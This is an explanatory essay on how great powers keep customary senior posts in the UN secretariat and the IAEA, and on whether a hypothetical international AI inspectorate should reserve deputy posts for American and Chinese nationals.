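# Reserving senior secretariat posts for great powers, and whether to do so in an AI inspectorate

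## What senior secretariat posts are and why their holders' nationality matters

A secretariat is the permanent staff of an international organisation, as distinct from the delegates whom member states send to its meetings. In the United Nations (UN) and several similar bodies, nationals of powerful states have held particular senior posts through successive appointments, although no written rule gives those states a right to the posts. The practice would matter for an international AI inspectorate, a body that checks whether states and the AI developers under their jurisdiction keep an agreement and reports its findings. No such body exists as of December 2026. Suppose that governments create one, and that it must report on two developers, one American and one Chinese. Each developer's government asks that one of its nationals serve as a deputy head. The other members must then judge whether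 agreeing would persuade the two powers to join, or would let each influence the reports on its own company and its rival's.

Both governments would probably also have delegates on the inspectorate's governing board, who could argue and vote on their behalf, whereas secretariat officials work for the organisation. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026), the nuclear verification specialist Tariq Rauf explains how this works at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Member states collectively fund the agency and instruct its Director General, who is a staff member under their authority, but no single government may give orders to him or to anyone below him. A government that wants more than its share of the collective say therefore has a reason to care who the staff are.

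### Ranks and appointments

The Secretary-General heads the UN secretariat, which had about 35,000 staff in 2018 according to *The Secretariat of the United Nations*. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appoints the Secretary-General, but only on the recommendation of the fifteen-member Security Council. Each of the council's permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a candidate. The United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General* sets out the public part of the process, in which states nominate candidates, who submit vision statements and answer questions in webcast dialogues. The council votes in secret. In early December 2026 it had still not agreed on a successor to António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*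 (2026). The leading candidate, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had eleven favourable votes out of fifteen in the tenth straw poll. Two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, either of which could block her.

A UN Secretary-General needs the consent of five governments to be appointed, and then chooses the senior staff. The historian and former UN official Thant Myint-U argues in *The Next Secretary-General, Secretariat Reform, and the Vexed Question of Senior Appointments* (2016) that dependence on those governments has constrained these choices since the UN's first years.

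The Deputy Secretary-General ranks directly below the Secretary-General, followed by Under-Secretaries-General, who run most departments, and then Assistant Secretaries-General. There used to be far fewer senior officials. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, had a top team of eight Assistant Secretaries-General, and the rank of Under-Secretary-General dates from the time of his successor, Dag Hammarskjöld. Thant Myint-U counts 21 Under-Secretaries-General and 19 Assistant Secretaries-General by April 1994.

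The Secretary-General has wide freedom in filling these ranks. According to *The UN's Senior Management Group*, a guide from the website Blue Smoke, which tracks senior UN appointments, the General Assembly has exempted these posts from the ordinary recruitment procedures, and the Secretary-General generally consults member states before deciding. Terms normally run for five years, but official announcements omit the length, so outsiders often have to read the expiry date off an official's security badge.

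The IAEA is smaller, and its work is closer to that of an AI inspectorate. Under its Statute, a Board of Governors drawn from the member states appoints the Director General for four years, with the approval of a General Conference of all members. The Director General then appoints everyone else. A Deputy Director General heads each department. The Department of Safeguards, which carries out inspections, had 848 staff from 95 countries in 2023 by the IAEA's count, with a core of over 275 inspectors. The deputy heads in the AI example would rank at about the level of a Deputy Director General, below the one official whom governments choose together and above nearly everyone who handles evidence.

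### Rules, customs and promises

*Chapter XV* of the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, deals with the conduct and selection of officials in two articles. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority. Member states undertake to respect the international character of the officials' work and not to try to influence them in doing it. A government that telephones its national in the secretariat to ask for a favour therefore breaks the Charter, even if the official ignores the request.

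Under Article 101 of the UN Charter, the "paramount consideration" in recruitment is to secure high standards of efficiency, competence and integrity, and recruiters must also pay due regard to drawing staff from as wide a geographical range as possible. *The Secretariat of the United Nations* relates that the International Court of Justice, interpreting the word "paramount" in 1987, held that merit normally outweighs any other consideration but is not the only one. Recruiters can therefore lawfully consider nationality. Nationality plays a much larger part in filling a reserved post, which by custom goes to nationals of a single state, because merit decides only among that state's candidates.

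The IAEA's rules follow the same pattern, but its Statute also favours large contributors by requiring due regard, after merit, to members' contributions as well as to geography. The Director General swears in the *Oath of Office* not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

These provisions do not by themselves stop officials from working on matters that concern their home state. Officials once dealt with the problem by recusing themselves. Ralph Bunche, an American who was among the closest aides of two Secretaries-General, stayed out of the UN's handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 because of his nationality. Thant Myint-U writes that people still expected this of top officials at the time, which suggests that the expectation has since weakened. Recusal would also solve only half of the problem in the AI example. If both deputies followed Bunche, each would take no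 part in the inspectorate's discussions of the home state's developer but could still join those about the rival state's developer.

A state's hold on a post can rest on a written rule that members have adopted and anyone can read and invoke, on a custom, or on a private promise. The UN's written rule is against reserving posts. General Assembly resolution 46/232 provides that a senior official's successor should have a different nationality, but custom has often prevailed over it. Blue Smoke reports frequent violations and describes several posts as "ringfenced", including the headship of peacekeeping, which had gone to five French nationals in a row. According to Thant Myint-U, however, the Secretary-General's stated position is that no post belongs to any member state, and that where he wants a particular nationality he will ask for a slate of candidates and refuse a single nominee.

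A private promise is a commitment by a candidate for the top job to give a government senior posts in return for its support. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted to settle the names of senior appointees before it would approve a new Secretary-General. According to Thant Myint-U, U Thant's grandson, U Thant refused to let governments dictate his team, and Moscow eventually gave way. In 2016 Thant Myint-U proposed that candidates publicly pledge to promise no posts and that governments pledge to claim none. A private promise binds one person for one term, and the other members may never learn of it. The founders of an AI inspectorate could instead reserve posts for American and Chinese nationals in the treaty, where every member would see them before joining, though a treaty clause would be much harder to drop later than a custom.

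### From an inspection to a finding

A finding is an inspectorate's stated conclusion about whether a state has kept its obligations. Seven steps lead to a finding: choosing sites, assigning inspectors, collecting evidence, analysing it, drafting, clearance and reporting. Two working models are the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

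At the IAEA, the group of staff responsible for each state draws up a yearly plan of activities in the field and at headquarters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW's Director-General notifies a state of the site to be inspected and issues a mandate that the inspectors may not exceed. A member that suspects another of cheating can also designate a site and request a "challenge inspection" of it.

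States have a direct say in who inspects them. The OPCW sends every member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors, and a state has 30 days to refuse any of them, with or without a reason. It may also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but it cannot remove anyone from an inspection team after being notified of that inspection. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team that carries out a challenge inspection. The ban does not apply to the officials at headquarters who receive the team's report.

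On site, OPCW inspectors interview employees, read records, ask for samples and choose which items to examine. Representatives of the inspected state may watch all of this and keep duplicate samples. At least two laboratories, chosen by the Director-General, must test any samples analysed off site. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the state its preliminary findings in writing.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) covers analysis and the steps that follow in more detail. A "state evaluation group", led by a country officer, compares the state's declarations with inspection results, satellite images and published material. It also weighs information that other governments volunteer, including some they gather by what the agency calls "national means". Only staff who need this material for their duties may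 see it. The group contacts the state about any inconsistencies and drafts a state evaluation report. At the OPCW, the inspectors themselves write the final report within ten days, and those who disagree may attach their differing observations. The inspected state can add comments before the report reaches the Director-General.

Clearance is the approval of a draft by more senior people. At the IAEA, the division that wrote a draft reviews it first, and the division's director must then clear it. A departmental committee and its subcommittee examine it next, as does a quality-assurance section in the office of the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General, who reports the results for all states to the Board once a year.

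Reports of possible breaches go through fewer steps. When inspectors report non-compliance, the IAEA's Statute requires the Director General to pass their report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to remedy this and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The OPCW's Director-General first asks the state to clear up uncertainties, and informs the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, if doubts remain or the facts suggest a breach.

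Much of this process is routine, but it requires judgement well before the end. The IAEA gives a state a clean conclusion when it has completed its checks and found no indication that it judges to be a concern, so somebody has to decide which anomalies matter. The agency says that teamwork and structured procedures keep individual bias small, but it was writing for member states that had questioned its methods, and it gave no measure of how well the procedures work. Inspectors in the field work in teams, with the inspected state watching. Far fewer people are involved by the time a draft is cleared, and the deputy head's office is among the last to review it before the Director General does.

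### Two predictions and four forms of acceptance

One prediction is that a great power will cooperate more with a body that has one of its nationals in a reserved senior post, because it will trust the body more or at least find it harder to dismiss as a tool of its rivals. A competing prediction is that the post gives the great power influence inside the body. The holder learns early what the inspectors have found, takes part in choices about sites and wording, and may expect a future career at home to depend on how those choices turn out.

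Giving a government's national a senior post can secure that government's cooperation and give it influence at the same time. A government might accept an inspectorate because its national can vouch that the staff treat its companies fairly, in which case the other members have given up very little for its cooperation. It might also accept because it expects its national to soften or delay an unwelcome report, in which case the other members have given it influence in exchange. They do worse still if the government takes the post, uses it, and rejects the findings anyway.

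A state can accept an inspectorate in four ways: by joining it, paying for it, admitting its inspectors, and abiding by findings against itself. It can do some of these without the others. Joining is a legal act that a state can undo; the IAEA's Statute lets members leave by written notice. A state can also stop paying and remain a member, though an IAEA member normally loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions. The Trump administration's funding cuts have hit the UN hard, according to ABC News, but the United States has kept its veto over the choice of the next Secretary-General.

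A state can deny inspectors access while its legal commitment to inspections remains in force, as Iran's case shows. In June 2025, Iran's parliament passed a law restricting the IAEA's work after attacks on the country that month, and Iran then denied inspectors access. Iran International's *Iran’s law on restricting IAEA work cannot bind agency, Grossi says* (2025) reports that the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its Board that September that Iran's safeguards agreement remained fully in force.

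Abiding by an adverse finding is the most demanding form of acceptance for a government, and it is hard to observe because most states never face such a finding. The OPCW secretariat had never formally charged a member with using chemical weapons until its investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* recounts. A government might join, pay and open its sites for years because it trusts its national serving as deputy head to keep any adverse finding from reaching the board. Outsiders could not tell its record from that of a government with nothing to hide.

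## How permanent members obtain and keep particular UN posts

### Great-power officials at the League and the early UN

The custom is older than the UN. The League of Nations, its predecessor, had the first large secretariat whose members owed loyalty to the organisation rather than to their governments. In 1920 the League's Council adopted a report in which the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, wrote that no nation or group of nations ought to have a monopoly in supplying the staff, but the great powers still took the top posts. *The German Attempt to Reform the League* (Lee, 1977) describes an unwritten agreement under which Britain and France divided the two highest posts, Secretary-General and Deputy. Italy, Japan and later Germany each had an Under-Secretary-General.

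The historian Haakon Ikonomou calls the League of Nations under-secretaries' posts essentially ambassadorial. An official's presence in Geneva showed that his government had normal relations with the League and was willing to work with it. The posts therefore depended on membership. Raymond Fosdick, an American, served as Under-Secretary-General for a few months and withdrew once it was clear that the United States would not join. When Japan, Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union left the League, their under-secretaries left too.

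Germany obtained its post by negotiating before it joined the League in 1926. An internal German estimate had put the country's claim at 41 to 59 secretariat positions. Lee writes that Secretary-General Sir Eric Drummond and a senior German diplomat settled on ten, including an under-secretaryship. Albert Dufour-Féronce, who held the under-secretaryship, attended the weekly meetings where the League's leading officials made policy.

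Germany then tried to keep such posts scarce. In 1930 most members of a committee on reforming the secretariat wanted five more Under-Secretaries-General. The German and Italian members dissented, because more posts at that rank would have made the existing ones worth less. Germans still complained of Anglo-French domination after Germany got the post, although a German diplomat, Ernst von Weizsäcker, had calculated that Germany had as many secretariat officials as France.

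The five permanent members chose Trygve Lie of Norway as the first UN Secretary-General in January 1946 mainly because of his nationality, as Ravndal (2016) explains in *The appointment of Trygve Lie as the first UN Secretary-General*. They weighed the choice together with other important positions and the location of the headquarters. According to Lie's memoir, *In the Cause of Peace* (1954), they had also reached an understanding in London about posts for their own nationals among his eight Assistant Secretaries-General. Each of the five members got one of these posts. Formally, the choice was Lie's, because the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/13(I)* authorised him to appoint these officials and decide their duties.

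*Administrative Staff*, a newspaper report of 17 February 1946, announced that Lie, in one of his first appointments, had chosen Sobolev, a diplomat from the Soviet embassy in London, to head the Department of Security Council Affairs. In 1972 another Soviet national was running political and Security Council affairs.

### How the bargain works

A candidate for Secretary-General needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto. Before voting formally, the council holds straw polls, in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". All the ballots look alike at first, but in later polls the permanent members use a different colour (Goldberg, 2026, *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*). A candidate can then learn that one of the five permanent members opposes them, but the council does not disclose which one.

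A candidate who receives a "discourage" vote has to guess which government cast it and find out what would change that government's mind. In PassBlue's *Backroom Deals Behind Secretary-General Candidate Races*, Aditi Gorur, who coordinates the campaign group 1 for 8 Billion, identifies this as the most dangerous moment for deals, since a permanent member's "discourage" vote often ends a candidacy. The government may name a post it wants for one of its nationals, though it seldom does so crudely. According to Envoy's *Murky Backroom Deals Keep Secretary-General Selection Process in the Shadows*, former candidates told Ben Donaldson, an adviser to the campaign, that governments clearly indicate their red lines. Other governments ask for nothing specific and expect a favour later.

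A candidate can credibly make such a promise because a new Secretary-General has many posts to fill and few limits on how to fill them. U Thant told American diplomats in 1971 that all senior staff customarily offered their resignations when a new Secretary-General took office. He considered this largely a formality, since he and Dag Hammarskjöld had asked nearly everyone to stay, but it allowed a new Secretary-General to replace any of them.

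The government can punish a broken promise. A Secretary-General who wants a second term needs the support of the same five governments again, and their cooperation in the meantime. Trygve Lie lost Soviet support by backing the American-led intervention in Korea. The Soviet Union opposed his reappointment and boycotted him after the General Assembly extended his term, and he resigned in 1952. That dispute was not about posts, but later Secretaries-General could see what might happen if they lost a permanent member's support.

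When the first appointee leaves, the government proposes another of its nationals. By then the Secretary-General may be someone who promised it nothing, but refusing would still anger a permanent member. Agreeing disappoints many other states, but each of them had only a small chance of getting the post. A single bargain can therefore start a custom that lasts for decades, even if no one renews the bargain.

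Governments without a veto can use money to obtain posts. Tom Fletcher, the British head of UN humanitarian affairs, has described donors who attached conditions to offers of more funds. By his account, one said it wanted three jobs and complained that it was not getting enough. The head of an AI inspectorate could face pressure from both vetoes and money. If the appointment required American and Chinese consent, either government could privately ask candidates to promise it a deputy's post, even if the treaty reserved none. Even without that requirement, a large contributor could make its payments depend on jobs.

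### What former officials allege

*Backroom Deals* (Donaldson and Carver, 2026), which 1 for 8 Billion published in June, is the most extensive investigation of these bargains. It draws on more than 40 interviews with former diplomats, candidates and senior officials. Gorur's summary gives 13 alleged attempts to trade support for a senior post. The allegations involve all five permanent members, and candidates seem to have agreed to about half of the proposed trades.

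The appointments are public facts, but the promises behind them are allegations based largely on interviews. Some of the conversations took place more than half a century ago. The campaign opposes the practice and published the study during a selection that it hoped to influence. The thirteen known cases also cannot show how often governments try to make such bargains, since successful, discreet ones are the least likely to come to light.

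The earliest deal that a candidate allegedly accepted was between Kurt Waldheim and China in 1971. Waldheim created a post of Under-Secretary-General for Political Affairs, Trusteeship and Decolonization and gave it to a Chinese national, seemingly in return for China not blocking his selection as Secretary-General. American diplomats wrote at the time that China's reasons for accepting Waldheim were unknown. In the US State Department's *Airgram From the Mission to the United Nations*, they wrote that China probably did not want to be the only state preventing a choice, or to let the General Assembly's session end without one. The People's Republic had taken over China's seat only that October, and any new Secretary-General would have faced pressure to find it a senior post because the other permanent members had them.

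The study alleges that in 1996 France asked for the headship of peacekeeping in return for supporting Kofi Annan, and that Annan agreed. French nationals have led the department since 1997.

In 2006 the United States and the United Kingdom each allegedly asked Ban Ki-moon to put one of their nationals in charge of political affairs. An American got the post, and the British settled for humanitarian affairs. Ten years later, Russia allegedly asked António Guterres for a senior headquarters role in return for accepting his candidacy. Guterres then created the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and appointed a Russian to head it. The study also alleges that he made a Spaniard his senior policy adviser at the request of Spain, which was then an elected member of the council with a vote but no veto. According to Envoy, the UN spokesman declined to comment when journalists asked about this.

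U Thant, who resisted Soviet demands over his team in 1961, also refused France's request that he appoint a French national as his chief of staff. France eventually dropped the demand, and U Thant served two terms. His case shows that permanent members do not always insist on their first request, though a candidate cannot know in advance whether a government is bluffing.

### A negotiation on the record

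Declassified telegrams in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume V* show the United States trying to keep the post of Under-Secretary-General for Special Political Affairs in 1971. Ralph Bunche, the American who held it, retired in October and died that December. U Thant had already agreed in June that an American should succeed Bunche. On 10 December, before the next Secretary-General had been chosen, the State Department suggested using the selection to make its wishes on administrative posts clear and to secure the under-secretaryship.

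Waldheim assured the American ambassador, George H. W. Bush, that he would appoint an American. In January 1972, newly in office, he asked the United States to release him from the commitment because he feared "tremendous opposition and demands from other big powers". A White House adviser recommended holding him to it, arguing that if other governments were pressing Waldheim, the United States needed an American beside him as a counterweight.

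Waldheim was particularly worried about Soviet and Chinese reactions. Bush told him that the Soviet Union had no grounds for complaint, since Waldheim had already reappointed the Soviet under-secretary, and that no country with a senior position would ever give it up. Three days later the Secretary of State, William Rogers, wrote in a telegram that the United States wanted the American in the post to have a political role, an office on the 38th floor near the Secretary-General, and a part in key decisions. He wrote that the post had balanced the Soviet one and would now have to balance a Chinese one too. He also maintained that the United States had always treated Americans in the secretariat as international civil servants.

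The United States was willing to give up Bunche's position in exchange for an under-secretaryship dealing with the General Assembly, if the new job included enough political work. In March it proposed F. Bradford Morse, a congressman. Waldheim was visibly disappointed and said people at the UN were talking about Morse's inexperience. An American official replied that appointing a member of Congress would increase Congress's confidence in the UN. Morse became an Under-Secretary-General that year.

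These papers are stronger evidence than later recollections, because officials wrote them in confidence while they were negotiating. They show that Waldheim made a commitment and that the United States held him to much of it. They do not show whether he made it before the council chose him, so they do not prove that he traded the post for an American vote. They also show that a state can claim a particular rank and access, and keep that claim when the department or title changes.

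Two of Waldheim's senior colleagues, Roberto Guyer and Brian Urquhart, had advised against replacing Bunche with another American. They warned that other states would distrust the office's advice even if its proposals stayed the same. Bush suspected that Guyer, an Argentine whom Waldheim wanted for the job, had personal reasons for saying so, but took Urquhart's warning more seriously.

### Which posts the permanent members hold

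In 2024, *Exploring Member State Dominance Over UN Senior Appointments*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, counted at least 30 senior posts that had each been held by several nationals of the same state since 2007. The count covers Under-Secretaries-General and Assistant Secretaries-General in the UN and its funds and programmes, but not in legally separate agencies. The table below lists the main UN secretariat posts that permanent members hold and their status in mid-2026, according to PassBlue and Envoy.

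| Post | State | Holders in the 2024 count | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace operations | France | Six since 1997 | Still French |
| Political and peacebuilding affairs | United States | Three since 2007 | Still American |
| Humanitarian affairs | United Kingdom | Five since 2007 | Still British (Tom Fletcher) |
| Economic and social affairs | China | Four since 2007 | Still Chinese |
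| UN Office at Geneva | Russia | Three, in 1993–2011 and since 2019 | A Russian heads the Geneva or the Vienna office |
| Counter-terrorism | Russia | Not in the count | Still Russian |

Envoy lists five French heads of peace operations, while the NYU researchers list six. The count excludes the counter-terrorism office because a post qualified only if more than one person of the same nationality had held it, and the office had only had one head. Carver, one of the two researchers behind the 2026 study, had earlier acknowledged that only the choice of later heads would show whether Russia had a lasting claim to the office.

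The permanent members account for 21 of the 30 posts. The United States has twelve in the researchers' table, though their text gives thirteen. The United Kingdom has five, Russia two, and France and China one each. Several of the American posts are outside the secretariat. Americans have headed UNICEF since 1947 and the World Food Programme since 1992.

Repeated nationality can be a coincidence, so not every entry reflects a great power's claim. Two Afghans led the UN mission in Kosovo in succession, for example, and nobody supposes that Afghanistan has a hold on that post. Timing is better evidence. The American hold on political affairs, the British hold on humanitarian affairs and the Chinese hold on economic and social affairs all began in 2007, Ban's first year in office. So did a Russian hold on a lower-ranking post for the rule of law and security institutions. The NYU Center on International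 Cooperation attributes all four to Ban's decisions at the start of his term, and Guterres kept the arrangement. This supports the claim that Ban distributed posts among the powers, but it does not show what he had promised them before the vote.

Russia's claim has moved between the UN offices in Geneva and Vienna. Russians headed Geneva until 2011, a Russian headed Vienna from 2010 to 2020, and a Russian has headed Geneva again since 2019. The researchers call this a "roving ring-fence".

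The 23 listed secretariat posts are about 15 percent of all secretariat posts at the two ranks, so most senior appointments fall outside the custom. In *Who Runs the International System?* (2019), Paul Novosad and Eric Werker traced the nationalities of the most senior secretariat officials over sixty years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries were the most overrepresented. Economic power, military power, democracy and investment in diplomacy all helped states win posts. National shares changed slowly. A state can therefore be well represented without a veto, but the permanent members are unusual in how long they have held particular departments.

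*The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats* (Michal Parízek and Matthew Stephen, 2021) found that the staff of UN bodies as a whole grew more representative of the world between 1997 and 2015. French nationals ran peace operations throughout that period. Senior ranks have changed only slightly. The UN's group of Western European and other states, which has 15 percent of the members, received about 48 percent of senior appointments between 1995 and 2022, and 44 percent in the last six of those years. An AI inspectorate could likewise recruit inspectors from dozens of countries while two governments kept control of the posts above them.

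### Why resolution 46/232 has not ended the practice

In resolution 46/232 of 1992, the General Assembly opposed monopolies on senior posts. It also said that, "as a general rule", a national of one state should not succeed another national of that state in such a post. The resolution is one of more than 15 since 1980 that called for an end to reserved posts, according to *Ringfencing and the General Assembly* (Carver, Donaldson and colleagues, 2023).

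The phrase "as a general rule" leaves room for exceptions, and according to Carver and colleagues, permanent members that want to protect their posts insist on including it. The briefing argues that exceptions must be unusual, whereas reserving a post means departing from the rule regularly and predictably. That reading is sensible, but the Secretary-General decides what counts as an exception, and he is also the official under pressure to make one.

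The Assembly has also weakened its own rule. Resolution 51/226 of 1997 reaffirmed that no post was the exclusive preserve of any state, but also recognised the Secretary-General's discretion over the two senior ranks. In a later case before the UN's appeals tribunal, the Secretary-General's lawyers called this discretion "vast" and argued that it allowed him to exempt himself from the staff regulations. Carver and colleagues reply that Article 101 of the UN Charter requires him to appoint staff under regulations established by the Assembly, and that its resolutions on senior posts are such regulations. On their reading, the Secretary-General has been breaking a binding rule for decades. Even if they are right, the Assembly has set no penalty for a breach.

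In 2003, 2005 and 2007 the Assembly stated the rule and asked the Secretary-General to report back with explanations. Later resolutions dropped the request and softened the language. The 2017 and 2019 resolutions opposed monopolies "as a general rule" but no longer repeated the ban on one national of a state succeeding another. In 2021 the Assembly welcomed the Secretary-General's efforts towards geographical balance and mentioned resolution 46/232 only by its number. Carver and colleagues wanted the Assembly to demand a prompt public explanation of every departure from the rule, but in 2023 it asked only for an annual written update on how the heads of UN bodies are chosen.

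The deeper obstacle is that a large majority in the Assembly can pass resolutions condemning reserved posts but cannot choose a Secretary-General without the Security Council. Small and medium-sized states do object. 1 for 8 Billion reports that in July 2026 the campaign presented its findings to the ambassadors of a group of 27 such states. None of these states can veto a candidate who gives a post to a great power.

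Stricter wording would not always have been enough either. Russia could keep one of the two offices by moving between Geneva and Vienna, while nationals of other states held the other. A ban on compatriots succeeding each other in a single post does not prevent this. If the founders of an AI inspectorate wanted to prevent permanent claims, their rule would have to cover all the deputies' posts together and bind the person who makes the appointments.

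### The deadlocked selection of 2026

By the end of November 2026 the Security Council had held ten straw polls on Guterres's successor, and every leading candidate faced opposition from at least one permanent member. On 30 November one of the two front-runners, Rebeca Grynspan, had more than the nine favourable votes required, but two permanent members opposed her. The other, Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates who entered late, had eight favourable votes and only one permanent member against her, according to ABC News.

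Grynspan needed to satisfy both objectors. Nusseibeh needed to satisfy one permanent member and find a ninth vote. An elected member could supply that vote, which would give it some of the leverage that Spain allegedly used in 2016. Three permanent members had opposed Nusseibeh ten days earlier. Promises could explain why only one still did, but so could a new view of her merits or a tactical vote against a rival. No deal over posts has come to light in this selection.

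A post would not satisfy every objection either, because a government that objects to a candidate's views may not drop its objection in exchange for a department. American officials, for example, were publicly hostile to another candidate, Michelle Bachelet of Chile, over her position on reproductive rights.

Some candidates have tried to rule out such deals. By June, four of the six then running, including Grynspan and Bachelet, had pledged to stay independent of member states in making senior appointments, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *New Report Reveals Backroom Deals between Former Candidates and Powerful Countries*. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, called the campaign's principles "common sense" but did not sign up to them. Outsiders could test a pledge only after the winner began making appointments, and even then the evidence would be ambiguous. A new Secretary-General who appoints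 another French head of peace operations might be keeping a secret promise or simply avoiding a quarrel with France.

Time pressure adds to the permanent members' leverage. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution* (Massoud, 2026) reports that after that poll the American ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside". After the tenth, he said that the council might need contingency plans. The UN has not said what will happen if Guterres's term ends before the council agrees on a successor. Some diplomats think a current Under-Secretary-General could serve as caretaker, and nationals of the permanent members hold several posts at that rank.

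## Which posts great powers hold at the IAEA and other arms inspection bodies

The permanent members' posts at the UN include the heads of peace operations and political affairs, two of the secretariat's most sensitive departments. At the IAEA, by contrast, nobody from the United States, Russia or China has headed the department that carries out inspections since at least the mid-1960s. For decades Americans have headed one of the agency's five other departments and Russians another, and Chinese nationals have run a third in recent years.

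### The departments and the rules for staffing them

Each of the IAEA's six departments has its own Deputy Director General, and all six deputies hold equal rank. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* describes the departments' work. Safeguards verifies states' declarations about their nuclear material, with three divisions each covering part of the world and a separate office for Iran. Management runs the budget, personnel, information technology and procurement. Nuclear Energy advises governments on building and operating power reactors, on fuel and on waste. Technical Cooperation supplies more than $70 million worth of equipment, services and training to about 100 countries and territories. Nuclear Safety and Security writes standards and prepares for accidents. Nuclear Sciences and Applications runs laboratories and promotes nuclear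 techniques in medicine, farming and water management.

Article VII of the IAEA Statute, which covers staff, makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the first consideration in recruitment, followed by "due regard" to members' contributions and to geographical spread. No clause reserves a department for any nationality.

In the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), the Director General compared each region's share of the staff with its share of the regular budget. North America had 31 fewer staff than its budget share implied, and the Far East had 52 fewer. Because the Statute refers to members' contributions, the United States and China can argue that they deserve more staff, but not that they deserve a particular department.

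### Who has held the posts

The table gives the heads of the six departments in five selected years. Some departments have changed their names over the period.

| Department | 1998 | 2006 | 2012 | 2017 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | United States (Waller) | United States (Waller) | United States (Dunn Lee) | United States (Hayward) | United States (Doane) |
| Nuclear Energy | Russia (Murogov) | Russia (Sokolov) | Russia (Bychkov) | Russia (Chudakov) | Russia (Chudakov) |
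| Technical Cooperation | China (Qian) | Mexico (Cetto) | Ghana (Aning) | China (Yang) | China (Liu) |
| Nuclear Safety and Security | Canada (Domaratzki) | Japan (Taniguchi) | France (Flory) | Spain (Lentijo) | France (Herviou) |
| Nuclear Sciences and Applications | Japan (Machi) | Germany (Burkart) | Malaysia (Mohamad) | Brazil (Malavasi) | Morocco (Mokhtar) |
| Safeguards | Switzerland (Pellaud) | Finland (Heinonen) | Belgium (Nackaerts) | Finland (Varjoranta) | Italy (Aparo) |

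Americans and Russians have held their posts without a break across these years. China's hold on technical cooperation is weaker. A Chinese national ran it in the 1990s, but a Mexican and then a Ghanaian held the post before it went to two Chinese nationals in a row. France may be acquiring a claim to nuclear safety, since three of the department's last four heads have been French. The latest, Karine Herviou, came from the French nuclear safety authority in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Head of the Department of Nuclear Safety and Security*. In June 2025 Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council without a Deputy Director General, though it had 61 professional staff at the agency, more than Russia or China.

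The IAEA's first Director General, Sterling Cole, was an American, and a Swiss official, Paul Jolles, ran administration during Cole's term. The American hold on management began under Cole's Swedish successor, Sigvard Eklund, when John Hall, an American, took over the department. This sequence suggests that the United States regarded the post as a substitute for the top job, though it does not prove that anyone agreed to such an exchange.

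Russia claims the longest hold on a senior IAEA post. Its deputy envoy in Vienna, Roman Ustinov, says every head of nuclear energy since the agency's founding has been a Soviet or Russian national, according to *Замглавы Ростехнадзора Ферапонтов назначен заместителем гендиректора МАГАТЭ*, a November 2026 report by the Russian state outlet Вести.Ру. Ustinov was defending a Russian appointment at the time, but the record since the 1990s supports him. Before that, nuclear energy and nuclear safety formed a single department, and a Soviet national, Leonard Konstantinov, was running it when he accompanied the Director General to Chernobyl after the 1986 disaster. The earliest years are harder to compare because the agency divided its work differently then.

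### The vacancies of 2026

Both the American and the Russian posts came up for appointment in November 2026. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, sent the Board's 35 members a note proposing a Russian for the nuclear energy post and an American for the management post, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). The same note proposed a North Macedonian as a director in the safeguards department, a rank below its head. Grossi offered the Board an informal briefing, but he had the authority to make the appointments himself.

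The Russian vacancy was an unusually good opportunity to break with custom. The agency had suspended Mikhail Chudakov, its head of nuclear energy since 2015, after an ethics investigation into his pseudonymous book, which contained derogatory remarks about women and sexual minorities. His proposed successor, Alexey Ferapontov, was the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator. That regulator had issued Russian operating licences for three of the six reactors at Ukraine's occupied Zaporizhzhia plant (Digges 2026, *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry*). Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 for his part in efforts to legitimise the seizure.

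Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries called the choice "a fundamental contradiction of the Agency's mandate" (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine condemns decision to hand world nuclear body lead role to sanctioned*). The European Union also objected. Grossi went ahead, and Ferapontov is due in Vienna in early 2027.

Grossi defended the appointment by saying that he was choosing a person with the right technical experience, not a country, and by pointing out that a Russian had held the post before. The second point would be irrelevant if only experience counted. Critics suspected a worse motive than habit, because Grossi was then running for UN Secretary-General and Russia could veto him. Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, told Digges that some experts saw the appointment as a kind of deal. But Russians had run the department for decades, so Russia would probably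 have kept it under a Director General with no such ambitions. The episode does show that the custom is strong, since it survived a scandal, a war and public opposition from Ukraine and the EU.

The episode also suggests that filling a post with no part in inspections could still affect them. The Department of Nuclear Energy does not verify anything at Zaporizhzhia, but Ukraine's foreign minister said the appointment would damage the agency's credibility, which its inspectors also need.

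### Why no great power has run safeguards

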